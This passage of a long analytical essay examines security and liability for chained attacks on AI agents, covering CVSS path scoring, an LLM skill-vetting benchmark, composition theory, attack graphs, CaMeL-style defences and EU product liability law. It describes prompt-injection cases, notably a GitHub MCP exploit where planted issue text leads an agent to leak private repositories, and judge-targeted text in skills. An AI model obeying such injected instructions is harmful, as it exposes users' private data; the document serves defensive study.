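1. If several steps are alternatives, the attacker will choose the easiest, so the highest exploitability score counts.
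2. If the attacker needs all of several steps, the hardest one limits the attack, so the lowest score counts.
3. If one stage prepares the way for another, the analyst first resets the later stage's attack complexity. It becomes low if most of the alternatives in the earlier stage have low complexity, and high otherwise. The lower of the two stages' scores then counts.
4. At the goal, the analyst adds the impact once and rounds up.

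Adding impact only at the goal avoids counting the same damage several times. It also allows the calculation to include steps that do no harm by themselves, which suits agents better than a method that requires every link to be a complete vulnerability.

In the paper's toy example, an attacker can take over the channel for prompts in either of two ways. One has an exploitability of 2.8 and low complexity, the other 1.6 and high complexity. The easier route counts, so the first stage scores 2.8. The complexities are tied, and a tie counts as high. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that the second stage, the prompt injection itself, then scores 2.1. The goal is a serious loss of confidentiality and nothing else:

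Path exploitability = min(2.8, 2.1) = 2.1

Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

Path score = 3.595 + 2.1 = 5.695, which rounds up to 5.7

Oddly, the adjustment for complexity lowers the path's score by 0.7 when the attacker has a second, harder way in. The attacker takes the easy route, but the unused hard route still makes the injection look harder. Without the hard route, the second stage's complexity would be low and its exploitability would rise to about 3.7. The first stage would then limit the path's score, which would be 6.4. Nagaraja and Bahsi call it conservative to count ties as high complexity, but a cautious defender would count them as low.

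Their method also scores the chain of flaws A and B differently from FIRST. Flaw A has the lower exploitability, 1.835, so the path would score 7.8, a point below FIRST's 8.8 and no higher than A alone. FIRST's score is better here. Flaw A is hard to exploit mainly because the attacker needs access to the computer, and flaw B provides that access. The path method carries only the complexity from one stage to the next, so it still lowers the score for an access requirement that flaw B has already met. It also doesn't solve FIRST's problem with an easy entry followed by a step that often fails, because it gives the later step low complexity if most of the ways in have low complexity.

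Under both methods, extra layers of defence do little to lower a chain's score. In Nagaraja and Bahsi's model of the healthcare assistant, hardening every way into the prompt channel lowers the path's exploitability from 3.89 to 1.62. Adding protections against the injection, including human approval, leaves it at 1.62. They see this as useful because it stops a company from paying twice for the same reduction. But a protection can fail, and EchoLeak's attackers had to get past four defences, which is surely harder than getting past only the strongest. A probability for each step could represent that added difficulty, but no one has reliable figures.

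Most of the unprotected paths in the healthcare study score about 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to their assumptions that most attacks come over the network, need no account or user interaction, and do one kind of serious harm. They also treat scope as unchanged throughout, which avoids one of the main disputes about agents. They recommend using the scores to compare defences and the tree to see where an attack could be stopped. The method is better suited to those uses than to deciding which of two products has the more severe flaw.

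### A language model as the analyst

*SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rate "skills", packages of instructions and sometimes scripts that people download to give an agent new abilities. The model reads a skill without running it, assigns a CVSS 4.0 vector, and classifies the skill as benign, suspicious or malicious. Ordinary software then calculates the score from the vector. Among skills that the researchers had labelled malicious, those that exposed data averaged a CVSS score of only 1.84, and those with supply chain problems averaged 2.30. The model classified these skills as suspicious despite their low average scores.

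Hossain and colleagues conclude that CVSS misses dangers in a skill's instructions rather than its code. That is plausible, because CVSS has no metric for how easily text can redirect an agent. But the same model chose the CVSS values and gave the verdicts, so the gap between them may partly reflect how the model chooses those values. An average of 1.84 can also come from a mixture of zeros and much higher scores.

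They propose a second score, the Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS), which has five parts, each rated from 0 to 3:

SARS = (2 × IFR + 1.5 × DG + 1.5 × AI + 2 × BR + 2 × CA) ÷ 2.7

IFR is how easily outside text can change what the skill does, DG is how sensitive its data is, and AI here means how irreversible its actions are. BR is how far the harm can spread, and CA is how much more dangerous the skill becomes in combination with others. The paper presents the data exposure and supply chain skills as low under CVSS and high under SARS, but their average ratings give about 5.1 in both cases, which is medium on the paper's own scale.

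CA matters most for chains but is the least informative part. Its average runs only from 1.80 to 2.19 across all the malicious categories, and even skills with no detected problem average 1.00. These values are a model's estimates of what a combination of skills might do, which is the sort of imagined chain that FIRST tells analysts not to score. Hossain and colleagues take the averages as confirmation that every malicious skill contributes to chains of attacks, but they didn't test the skills in combination.

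The share of labelled skills flagged as vulnerable also depended heavily on the judge model, ranging from 35% with one to 95% with another. These were fairly small or old open models, so current ones might agree more closely. The paper also reports no missed attacks or false alarms in a test of 78 malicious and 22 harmless skills, but its results table gives a precision of 0.96, which would mean about three false alarms.

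In one case, the judge gave a skill for controlling Windows computers a CVSS score of 10 and recorded that attackers were already exploiting it. Nothing in the paper supports the claim of exploitation, and the judge couldn't have observed it because it only reads files. The marketplace's review called the same skill suspicious with medium confidence. Hossain and colleagues recommend combining the verdicts of several models, which should reduce individual errors like this one. They also acknowledge that a skill's author can include text addressed to the judge. Combining verdicts would help less against that, because several judges may all follow the text.

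## What research on composition says about combining secure parts

Scoring methods for chains mostly estimate how dangerous a combination might be. Older research addressed a stricter question, whether a system made entirely of provably secure parts is itself secure. Often it isn't, and the proofs show why. Researchers did most of this work on military computers and cryptographic protocols, under assumptions that tend not to hold for AI agents.

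A hypothetical school office has an agent with two tools. One can only open pupils' records, and the other can only post notices on the school's public website. A reviewer who checks each tool separately can reasonably approve both. But the tools share the agent's context, the running text that the model reads and continues. If the agent opens a record and then writes a notice, the record can end up on the website even though neither tool exceeded its limits.

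The school's rule is that no record reaches the public. Neither tool can break that rule alone, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two was at fault. The agent is arguably a third part, and the insecure one, because it carries records to a public outlet. That explanation works for this example, but other systems leak even though every part meets its definition of security.

### The confused deputy

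*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by Hardy, tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its engineers gave a compiler permission to write to the folder where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same folder. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so it did, and the billing information was lost.

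Hardy asks "Who is to blame?" The code that produced the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. They couldn't have made it refuse to write in that folder, because some users might have a legitimate reason to put output there. A special check for the billing file would have missed other sensitive files. Hardy concludes that the code became wrong when the engineers added the permission, but that they could have discovered this only by examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. His conclusion identifies the change that caused the problem but doesn't establish that anyone was careless.

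The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the engineers who installed it, and it had no way to specify which authority it was using. Hardy's remedy is a capability, a token that identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

Capabilities work well when it is clear whose request a program is carrying out. The compiler's programmers had written separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so each piece could use its own token. In an agent, the user's request and a stranger's email are in the same context, and the model may use a legitimate capability for the stranger's purposes. A narrow set of capabilities still limits the damage. Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave the first formal definition of a program free from confused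 deputy attacks in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They related it to the integrity of information flow, meaning whether untrusted input can influence things it shouldn't.

### Two secure systems that leak when connected

The best-known definition of secrecy in this research is noninterference. As SRI's *Computer security theory of noninterference* explains it, one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first part does can influence what the other later sees. Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, give the original test, which Goguen and Meseguer devised for systems whose outputs depend only on their inputs. Take any sequence of inputs, delete the secret ones, and run the system again. The public outputs must not change:

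public outputs(all inputs) = public outputs(inputs with the secret ones deleted)

The school's agent fails this test if the website would read differently when a pupil's record changed.

In many systems, the inputs don't fully determine the behavior. For these, Brackin and colleagues use a broader property called deducibility security, which requires that an outsider can't rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs from what they observe.

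*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examines what happens to such properties when systems are connected. Brackin, McCullough and colleagues give an example with two systems, A and B. System A receives secret signals and can also send them whenever it likes. At some point it publicly announces "stop", followed by "odd" or "even" for the total number of secret signals it has received and sent. The announcement reveals nothing about the secret inputs, because A might have sent one extra signal and changed the answer. System B works the same way, except that it makes its announcement when it receives a "stop" from outside.

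Now connect the two so that each receives the secret signals the other sends, and A's "stop" goes to B. Let *s* be the number of signals that pass between them, and let *a* and *b* be the numbers of secret inputs that A and B receive from elsewhere. A announces whether *a* + *s* is odd or even, and B does the same for *b* + *s*. Adding the two counts gives:

(*a* + *s*) + (*b* + *s*) = *a* + *b* + 2*s*

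Since 2*s* is always even, the announcements differ exactly when *a* + *b* is odd. If three signals pass between the systems and there are no secret inputs from elsewhere, both announce "odd". If A then receives one secret input, it announces "even" while B still announces "odd", and anyone who reads both knows that somebody entered a secret. The unpredictable signals hide the inputs in each system separately, but they cancel out when an outsider compares the two announcements.

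Both systems satisfy the definition and the connection only passes signals along, so the leak does not come from an insecure third part. The leak is tiny, but Brackin and colleagues note that several slightly leaky systems can combine into a very leaky one.

Their solution is a stronger property called restrictiveness. Roughly, a public input must have the same visible effect whether or not a secret input came just before it. System B fails because one more secret signal before "stop" changes its announcement. Brackin and colleagues prove that connecting restrictive systems always produces another restrictive system.

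The proof requires each system to accept any input at any time, and every input and output to have a correct secrecy label. Correct labels are hard to assign for an agent because once a record is in the context, anything the model writes afterwards might depend on it. A cautious designer would therefore have to label all later output secret, which would prevent the school's agent from posting anything for the rest of the session, including the lunch menu.

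### Why loops are difficult

McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, worked out which secrecy properties survive which kinds of connection. The table shows what happens when two systems with the same property are joined:

| Property | What it requires | One system feeds the other | Each feeds the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any public behaviour can occur alongside any secret behaviour | Survives | Survives |
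| Noninference | Deleting all secret inputs and outputs from a possible history leaves another possible history | Survives | Survives |
| Generalised noninterference | What outsiders saw could have happened with any secret inputs | Survives | Depends on the systems |

McLean re-examined one of McCullough's counterexamples and concluded that "feedback is the culprit". These properties all require that some alternative history was possible, so that an outsider can't tell which one happened. When two systems feed into each other, each must accept the other's output at every step, which rules out many of the alternatives. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) then proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when systems are connected without feedback, and gave a method for preserving it when they are connected with feedback.

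An agent's model sends output to a tool, and the tool's output returns to the model. This is a feedback loop, so the simplest guarantees don't apply. The two properties that survive feedback, separability and noninference, aren't much help either. Separability also prevents public material from influencing secret work, which would rule out an assistant that reads the web to help with a confidential report. Noninference allows such an assistant, but McLean considers the property too weak in general, because secret inputs can still affect public outputs.

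McLean's analysis also shows that a secure system can become insecure when a developer removes some of its behaviour. If a system allows every combination of secret input and public output, someone who sees the outputs learns nothing about the inputs. If an update then restricts the system to histories in which each public output repeats the previous secret input, that person can read the secrets, even though the update added no new behaviour.

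### Definitions that survive combination

Cryptographers had a similar problem with protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages. A protocol could be secure when it ran alone but fail when two copies ran at once. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) proposed a definition of security that requires a protocol to stay secure whatever else is running.

The definition starts with an ideal version of the task, in which a trusted party collects everyone's inputs, computes the results and gives each participant their own. The real protocol has no trusted party. To compare the two versions, Canetti adds an "environment", a program that represents everything outside the protocol, including users and other protocols. The environment supplies the inputs, receives the outputs and exchanges information with the attacker throughout. The protocol is secure if, for every attacker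 on the real version, there is an attacker on the ideal version such that no environment has more than a negligible chance of telling the two versions apart.

An earlier definition by Canetti let the environment interact only before and after the protocol ran. Allowing it to interact throughout makes the definition much harder to satisfy, but it leads to a theorem that holds even in surroundings the protocol's designer never considered. If a larger system is secure with the ideal version of a component, it stays secure when the real protocol replaces that component.

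But someone must first write down the ideal version. This is fairly easy for two computers agreeing on a secret key, because both should get the same random key and nobody else should learn it. It's much harder to specify what a trusted party would do if asked to "deal with my email". The guarantee is also only as good as the specification. A file server that writes whatever it is told to can match its specification exactly and still be half of what Cyata called a "toxic combination". An agent's tools also share a great deal through the context, and components that share data or subroutines need extra theory, which Canetti leaves to other papers.

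Datta, Franklin and colleagues take an approach closer to ordinary software engineering in *On Adversary Models and Compositional Security* (2011). They assume that an attacker can run any program, but that the program can act only through a fixed set of interfaces, such as functions for sending messages or opening files. The analyst proves what each trusted component does, proves that no interface can break certain conditions, and combines these facts into a conclusion about the whole system.

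They call a property local if it concerns only one component's actions, and they show that local properties survive combination. Most security properties aren't local. In their example, B acknowledges a message only after receiving it. If an impostor can send acknowledgements in B's name, A can't safely conclude from one that B received the message, even if B always follows this rule.

Prompt injection breaks the same assumption. An agent's integrator might prove that the software sends mail only when the model calls for it. But if the model can mistake a stranger's text for the user's, this proof doesn't show that the user wanted the mail sent.

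Datta and colleagues also describe a case from real hardware. Some computers contain a protected chip that records which programs have been loaded, so that a remote party can check them. The protocol for this check was secure as long as only programs already on the record could add to it. A later extension of the standard introduced an instruction that let an unrecorded program start with full access to the chip and add false entries. The protocol hadn't changed, but as with Hardy's compiler, an addition elsewhere broke an assumption that correct code depended on.

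Their method detects such problems because it requires anyone who adds an interface to check it against the old conditions. People often add tools to agents, usually without a list of conditions to check. A tool that runs commands is especially problematic because it gives the agent access to most of what the computer can do, which leaves few conditions an analyst could rely on.

### Attack graphs

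A proof of security requires a precise description of the system and a clear goal. Attack graphs are a more modest tool, used to show what an attacker could reach by combining flaws that are assumed to exist in parts of a system.

Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, describe how their tool MulVAL finds the routes an attacker could take to a given goal. It starts with facts about a network, such as which programs run on each computer, which flaws a scanner has found, and which computers can connect to each other. It then applies rules, such as that if a program has a flaw that lets outsiders run code, and the attacker can connect to the program, the attacker can run code on the computer hosting it. Each conclusion may satisfy the conditions of another rule, and the tool continues until it has found every route to the goal.

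In one example, an attacker takes over a public web server and uses it to reach a file server. The attacker then replaces a shared program on the file server and waits for an employee to run it. Either a coding flaw or a careless setting can let the attacker change the file server's contents. The graph includes both routes, so the method suits attacks on agents, where permissions and features matter as much as errors.

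Attack graphs can grow very quickly. Ou and colleagues found that an earlier tool needed 10 million connections to represent a network of 10 computers with five flaws each, because every point in its graph described the state of the entire network. Each point in MulVAL's graph is a single fact, and the tool handled 1,000 computers on an ordinary machine of the time. Many tools also assume that attackers keep any access they gain, which reduces the number of cases to consider. Even so, *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters* (2025) reports that newer models still have the scaling problem, and proposes running the calculation on supercomputers.

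Incomplete data is a more serious weakness. Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, compared MulVAL's predictions with the results of a two-day exercise in which two teams attacked 199 computers belonging to eight fictitious organisations. The attackers compromised 29% of the computers that MulVAL had marked as impossible to compromise. They were more than three times as likely to compromise these computers as the ones it had marked as possible to compromise.

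That is worse than having no predictions at all, but it doesn't mean the logic was wrong. Sommestad and Sandström mainly blame inaccurate scanner results and the way MulVAL interpreted information about vulnerabilities. The exercise was also artificial, with poorly updated software and simulated employees who clicked every link. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, found that reliance on limited or synthetic data still makes it hard to validate methods and compare them fairly.

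An attack graph for one person's agent would be small, so missing facts would be a bigger problem than scale. The graph would have to include the installed tools, the standing permissions, and details such as the fact that Git runs programs named in a repository's settings. Without that last fact, the graph would miss the route to code execution through the Git and Filesystem servers. It would also go out of date quickly. *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (2026) points out that researchers usually compute these graphs from a snapshot, whereas an agent's user can add a tool with one click.

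The model is hard to represent in an attack graph because it doesn't follow injected instructions every time. A cautious analyst would assume that it always does, so the graph would show how much damage an injection could do but not how likely that damage is. Nagaraja and Bahsi note that the configuration details needed for attack graphs often become available only late in development or after deployment. For an agent, the deployer may therefore have these details while the component makers have the expertise to write the rules.

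### A dangerous flow without a coding error

In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* demonstrated an attack that resembles the school example. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent work with a user's public and private repositories. An outsider could open an issue in a public repository and put hostile instructions in it. When the user's agent read the issue, it could follow the instructions, fetch information from a private repository and disclose it.

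Invariant Labs called the prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP critical, though it involved no error in the server's code. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, considered it an architectural issue. Developers could avoid it by checking each of the agent's actions, but the researchers suspected that many would choose "always allow". According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the server gave the agent access to private material because it worked through the user's own account.

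GitHub's ordinary access control couldn't detect anything wrong, because the user was entitled to read the private repository and to write in the public one, and no rule covered doing one after the other. Brackin and colleagues describe an older military model, Bell-LaPadula, that contains such a rule. It gives every untrusted program a secrecy level and forbids the program to write to anything below that level. Under this rule, an agent that could read private repositories couldn't write in public ones. That would have stopped the leak, but it would also stop a programmer from using the agent to publish part of a private project.

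### Counting capabilities

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison called the demonstration an instance of the lethal trifecta because a single server gave the agent private data, hostile instructions and a way to send information out. A few weeks later, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned users about combining tools with these three characteristics.

The trifecta works like a very small attack graph, with three facts and one rule. It checks only whether private data could reach an outsider, not whether it does, so it will flag some harmless arrangements. People can apply it without any theory or special software, but they need to count capabilities rather than tools. The calendar attack on Claude Desktop used two tools, but the one that ran commands could both read private files and send them out.

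Meta's Rule of Two allows an unsupervised agent at most two of the three capabilities, and broadens the third to include changing things as well as communicating. Even two can be too many, since an agent that reads hostile text and can change a public website could deface it without access to anything private.

Both rules are hard to follow. An assistant that reads email, searches private documents and sends replies has all three capabilities, and this is roughly what people want from an office assistant. Under the Rule of Two, a person would have to supervise it, which brings back the problem of users who approve everything.

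### Tracking where data came from

A more precise approach lets an agent have all three capabilities but restricts what may pass between them. Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published one such design, CaMeL, in 2025. It uses two language models. The first receives the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program that specifies which tools to call and in what order. The second extracts values from emails, web pages and similar material, but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where every value came from, and checks each tool call against a set of policies.

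This restores two assumptions of the older theorems. Values have labels again, so the software can block data from a private repository from being put into a public one. The model that plans the work never reads the stranger's text, so it can't mistake that text for the user's, and a calendar entry couldn't have added a step that runs code.

In tests with 2025 models, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks, while enforcing its security guarantees. An undefended agent completed 84%. Losing seven percentage points seems acceptable in exchange for a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model recognising hostile text, at least in an office full of confidential documents.

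The average loss conceals differences between tasks, though. The design works well for tasks that can be planned in advance, such as finding an invoice and paying it. It works poorly for requests like "do what this email asks", because the plan depends on text the planning model isn't allowed to read. Microsoft researchers' FIDES, also from 2025, lets the model plan as it goes, while deterministic software tracks labels for secrecy and trustworthiness and blocks calls that would violate a policy. This is more flexible, but the labels become more restrictive as the agent reads more, much as they did for the school's agent.

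Under both designs, someone still has to set the policies, such as that pupils' records may go to a parent but not to the website, or that an invoice's account number may come from an email only if the supplier is already known. CaMeL's guarantee covers actions and the movement of data but not the truth of what the agent tells its user, so a stranger's email could still distort a summary.

### Who can enforce a rule for the whole

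Whoever enforces a rule about a flow of data has to see where the data comes from and where it goes. In the school example, the maker of the posting tool receives only the text of a notice and can't tell that part of it came from a pupil's record. The integrator can tell, because its software handles every tool call and result. The integrator is therefore usually the party best placed to keep labels and check calls, while the deployer is better placed to decide which flows are acceptable.

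In the GitHub demonstration, the component maker was also well placed to prevent the leak. GitHub hosted both the private data and the public repository, and the same server handled access to them, so GitHub could have blocked private material from moving into public repositories within a session. If the agent had read a file through someone else's server, GitHub could only have helped by telling the integrator which repositories were public.

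The work of Datta and colleagues suggests a similar division of responsibility. Component makers are responsible for proving what their own parts do and describing the interfaces precisely. Whoever adds a part has to check that it doesn't break a condition the others depend on. Unless the integrator's software does this check, it falls to the user who adds an MCP server to a finished agent, and that user probably can't do it.

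A party can be well placed to prevent an attack without being to blame for it. In the odd-and-even example, redesigning either system could stop the leak, and the mathematics doesn't make one designer more responsible than the other. Tymshare's engineers could have found the compiler's problem, but only by examining every situation in which it wrote a file. Whether they should have depends on how much work that was and how foreseeable the loss was. Anthropic was well placed to add a check in the calendar dispute, but whether it was wrong not to also depends on what it knew, what it had promised its users, and how much useful work the check would have prevented.

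## Who answers for a chain under causal theory and the law

The simplest way to decide who should answer for an attack is to ask who caused it. Courts usually start with the but-for test, which counts something as a cause of a loss if the loss would not have happened without it. Each of the three links in the SearchLeak chain passes this test, because the attack needed all of them. So do the employee's click and the attacker's decision to send the hyperlink. The test identifies causes but doesn't rank them.

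The test can also miss causes when an attack has more than one way to succeed. Suppose an assistant obeys a stranger's text and sends private data out through two exits at once, a picture and a link preview. The maker of each exit can truthfully say that the theft would have happened without that exit, so neither passes the test, although the thief needed at least one of them. Lawyers can avoid this result with Richard Wright's NESS test, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the loss. Both exits pass, because the injection plus either exit would have been enough. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with a mathematical definition of causation that can also measure how much each cause mattered.

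### An injection and two exits

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a cause's degree of responsibility as

1 ÷ (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. In an election won 6–5, each winning voter has a degree of 1, because one changed vote would reverse the result. If the vote was 11–0, five other people would have to change their votes before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

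In the example with two exits, the attack fails without the injection, so N is 0 and the injection's degree is 1. Closing one exit stops the attack only if the other is also closed, so N is 1 and the degree is 1/2 for each exit. The degrees rank the links, but they can't serve as shares of a bill because they add up to 2.

The Shapley value does give shares. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that economists first used it to divide a profit that several producers had earned together. To apply it to an attack, add the links one at a time in every possible order and note which link completes the attack:

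| Order of the links | Link that completes the attack |
|---|---|
| Injection, exit A, exit B | Exit A |
| Injection, exit B, exit A | Exit B |
| Exit A, injection, exit B | Injection |
| Exit A, exit B, injection | Injection |
| Exit B, injection, exit A | Injection |
| Exit B, exit A, injection | Injection |

The injection completes the attack in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. Each exit completes it in one order, so each has a share of 1/6. According to *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), this is the only way to divide a group's blame among its members that has a certain set of desirable properties.

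These numbers depend on how the analyst describes the attack, so they are less objective than they look. If the analyst splits the integrator's part into two necessary links, accepting the stranger's text and letting the assistant search old mail, there are four links and 24 orders. Exit A then completes the attack only if it comes after both of the integrator's links and before exit B, which happens in two orders. Its share falls to 1/12, as does exit B's, and the integrator's total rises from 2/3 to 5/6, although the product hasn't changed. The same arithmetic applies if the extra link is the attacker, who then takes 5/12 of the blame.

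An exit's degree of responsibility also depends on whether the data used it. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, so Billy's throw is not a cause and has a degree of 0, even though it would have broken the bottle a moment later. An exit that was open but unused would likewise have a degree of 0. In EchoLeak, this would apply to the SharePoint service that Aim Labs tried before it switched to Teams, although Microsoft had good reason to repair both.

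### Knowledge, cost and many hands

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions. They account for knowledge in a separate measure, the degree of blame. This is the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected before acting, averaged over the situations they thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

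Suppose the maker of exit A thinks there is a 20% chance that an attacker will steal data through it, and that in half of such thefts a second exit would carry the data out at the same time. Its degree of blame is

0.2 × (0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.15

If a researcher's report then raises the 20% to 80%, the degree of blame rises to 0.6. The component hasn't changed, but its maker now has much less excuse for not fixing it. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may care more about what someone should have known than about what they did know. That would matter for Cline, whose maintainers did not answer a researcher's warning for weeks.

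*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reviews other factors that researchers have proposed, including a party's role, its capability and whether the harm was objectively foreseeable. It also reports the criticism that Shapley shares may assign more blame for a failed task to the people who contributed more to it. A file tool that does most of an agent's useful work could receive a larger share for the same reason, because it will also be part of most attacks. The shares also don't reflect legal duties or promises, so a restriction that a product claims to enforce can receive the same share as a feature that merely seems generous.

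The shares also don't reflect the cost of prevention. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 for placing a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent the next one. Suppose the theft through two exits would cost €100,000. The integrator could prevent it with a check that costs €20,000, while the maker of each exit could close it for €4,000. Closing both exits would cost least, at €8,000, but neither maker can prevent the theft alone, and each may decide not to pay in case the other doesn't.

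If the integrator bears the loss, it can pay both makers to close their exits, or replace their components, and save €12,000 compared with building its own check. This is a good argument for making integrators answer first, even when someone else can make the cheapest repair. The argument is weaker when the integrator has no practical way to learn about the flaw or to influence the component's maker.

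In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson used the phrase "problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding any one official responsible for the result of a government decision when many officials contributed to it. Exploit chains have the same problem, with companies in place of officials. Each company may have made a reasonable decision about its own part, and a victim outside all of them can't easily find out which decision mattered. One solution, used in European product liability law, is to let the victim claim from any company involved and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves.

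### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for damage their defective products cause, even if the manufacturers weren't careless. It treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. An assistant like Copilot is therefore a product even though it runs on Microsoft's computers.

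The Directive covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, explains that the original text gave 9 December and was later corrected. Products already on the market, including the versions that researchers attacked in 2025 and 2026, stay under the 1985 directive. But an update that substantially modifies an older product counts as a new release, so agents that change often may soon come under the new rules.

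EU countries have to write the Directive into national law by 9 December, and many will be late. Reed Smith found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and 12 other countries had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in early October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's parliament still had no government bill on 4 December. A victim in a country without the new law normally can't rely on the Directive directly against a private company, but courts there must interpret existing law to fit the Directive as far as possible.

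A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect. Under the final text from the Council of the European Union, courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product and how other products used with it will foreseeably affect it. This helps victims of chained attacks considerably. For example, the maker of a Git server can't defend it as safe on its own if programmers would obviously run it alongside a tool that writes files.

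Warnings don't make a defective product safe. According to the introduction to the EU Directive, manufacturers can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect, and foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as misuse caused by lapses of concentration. These points weaken the argument that users accept the danger when they choose their tools or switch off approvals, although courts will still consider the instructions.

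The manufacturer of a finished product is liable for defects in the components it built in, and a component's manufacturer is also liable if the component made the product defective. The component's manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the finished product's design or in instructions from the finished product's manufacturer. Anthropic could use this defence for MCP's launch command, because the integrators decided who could supply it.

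Tools that users add themselves are a harder case. Under the European Union's explanation, an integrator doesn't consent to another company's component merely by making a connection possible, recommending a brand or not forbidding the component. But if a television maker presents its product as including a video app, it answers for that app even when the buyer has to download it from another company's website. Claude Desktop's one-click extensions fall between these examples. However a court ruled on them, it could still find the assistant itself defective for failing to cope with tools that users would predictably add.

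When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then seek contributions from the others, and national law determines how much each owes. An integrator can agree in advance not to seek contributions from small software makers.

Companies can't reduce what they owe the victim by blaming the attacker. The Directive's introduction mentions the case of an outsider who exploits a security vulnerability. The victim's own negligence can reduce or cancel the payment, and the Directive gives the example of failing to install an available security update. A manufacturer can't use contract terms to limit its liability to the injured person, so Anthropic's statement that users remain responsible for everything Claude does in their browser would not block a claim under these rules.

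Manufacturers are also liable for missing security updates while they can supply them, although the Directive doesn't require them to offer updates. They can avoid liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. This defence is unlikely to help much in prompt injection cases, since researchers have discussed the problem openly for years, but it might cover a new way of combining features.

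Victims normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal connection between them. In a case involving an agent, this could mean reconstructing what a model read and did months earlier. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they must presume a defect if it refuses. If a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that the defect or the causal connection is likely.

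The Directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company is liable for the software's defects, not the volunteers who wrote it. Free software can still be commercial, for instance when the supplier provides it in exchange for personal data and uses that data for more than improving security or compatibility. Anthropic gave the Git server away as an example for developers, so a court would have to decide whether that was a commercial activity.

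### Most corporate data theft falls outside the Directive

These rules would still do nothing for the victims of most of the chains that researchers have demonstrated, because the Directive limits who can claim and for what. Only people can claim, not companies. According to the final text from the Council of the European Union, the damage has to be one of three kinds:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
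- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for work

The rule for data is stricter than the rule for property. A laptop used both at home and for work is covered, but a file used for both isn't. The European Union also distinguishes destroying data from leaking it, and doesn't treat lost privacy or purely economic loss as creating liability by themselves.

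An attacker who used EchoLeak against a company would have copied its business documents. The company couldn't claim, the data was for work, and nothing was destroyed. The same is true of SearchLeak. The Git server could destroy files as well as read them, so someone who lost private files might have a claim, but a programmer who lost a client's project would not have one. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand will have to pay for harm to people but not for money the agent loses, and JPMorgan leaves such losses from its own agent with the customer.

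Victims whose personal data leaks can also seek compensation under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and companies can sue their suppliers for breach of contract. Neither option makes every supplier in a chain answerable in the way the Directive does. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that the Commission defended the withdrawal in October 2026, after members of the European Parliament asked for the proposal back.

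### Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to make and maintain secure products, rather than to compensate victims. Most of the Act doesn't apply yet, and Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* gives 11 December 2027 as the date for its main obligations.

From that date, a manufacturer that builds in other companies' components, including open-source ones, must take reasonable care that they don't compromise its product's security. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must deal with the problem in its own product and tell whoever maintains the component. Such reporting currently depends largely on goodwill. Under these rules, an integrator using MCP's launch command could not have treated the kit's safety as entirely Anthropic's concern.

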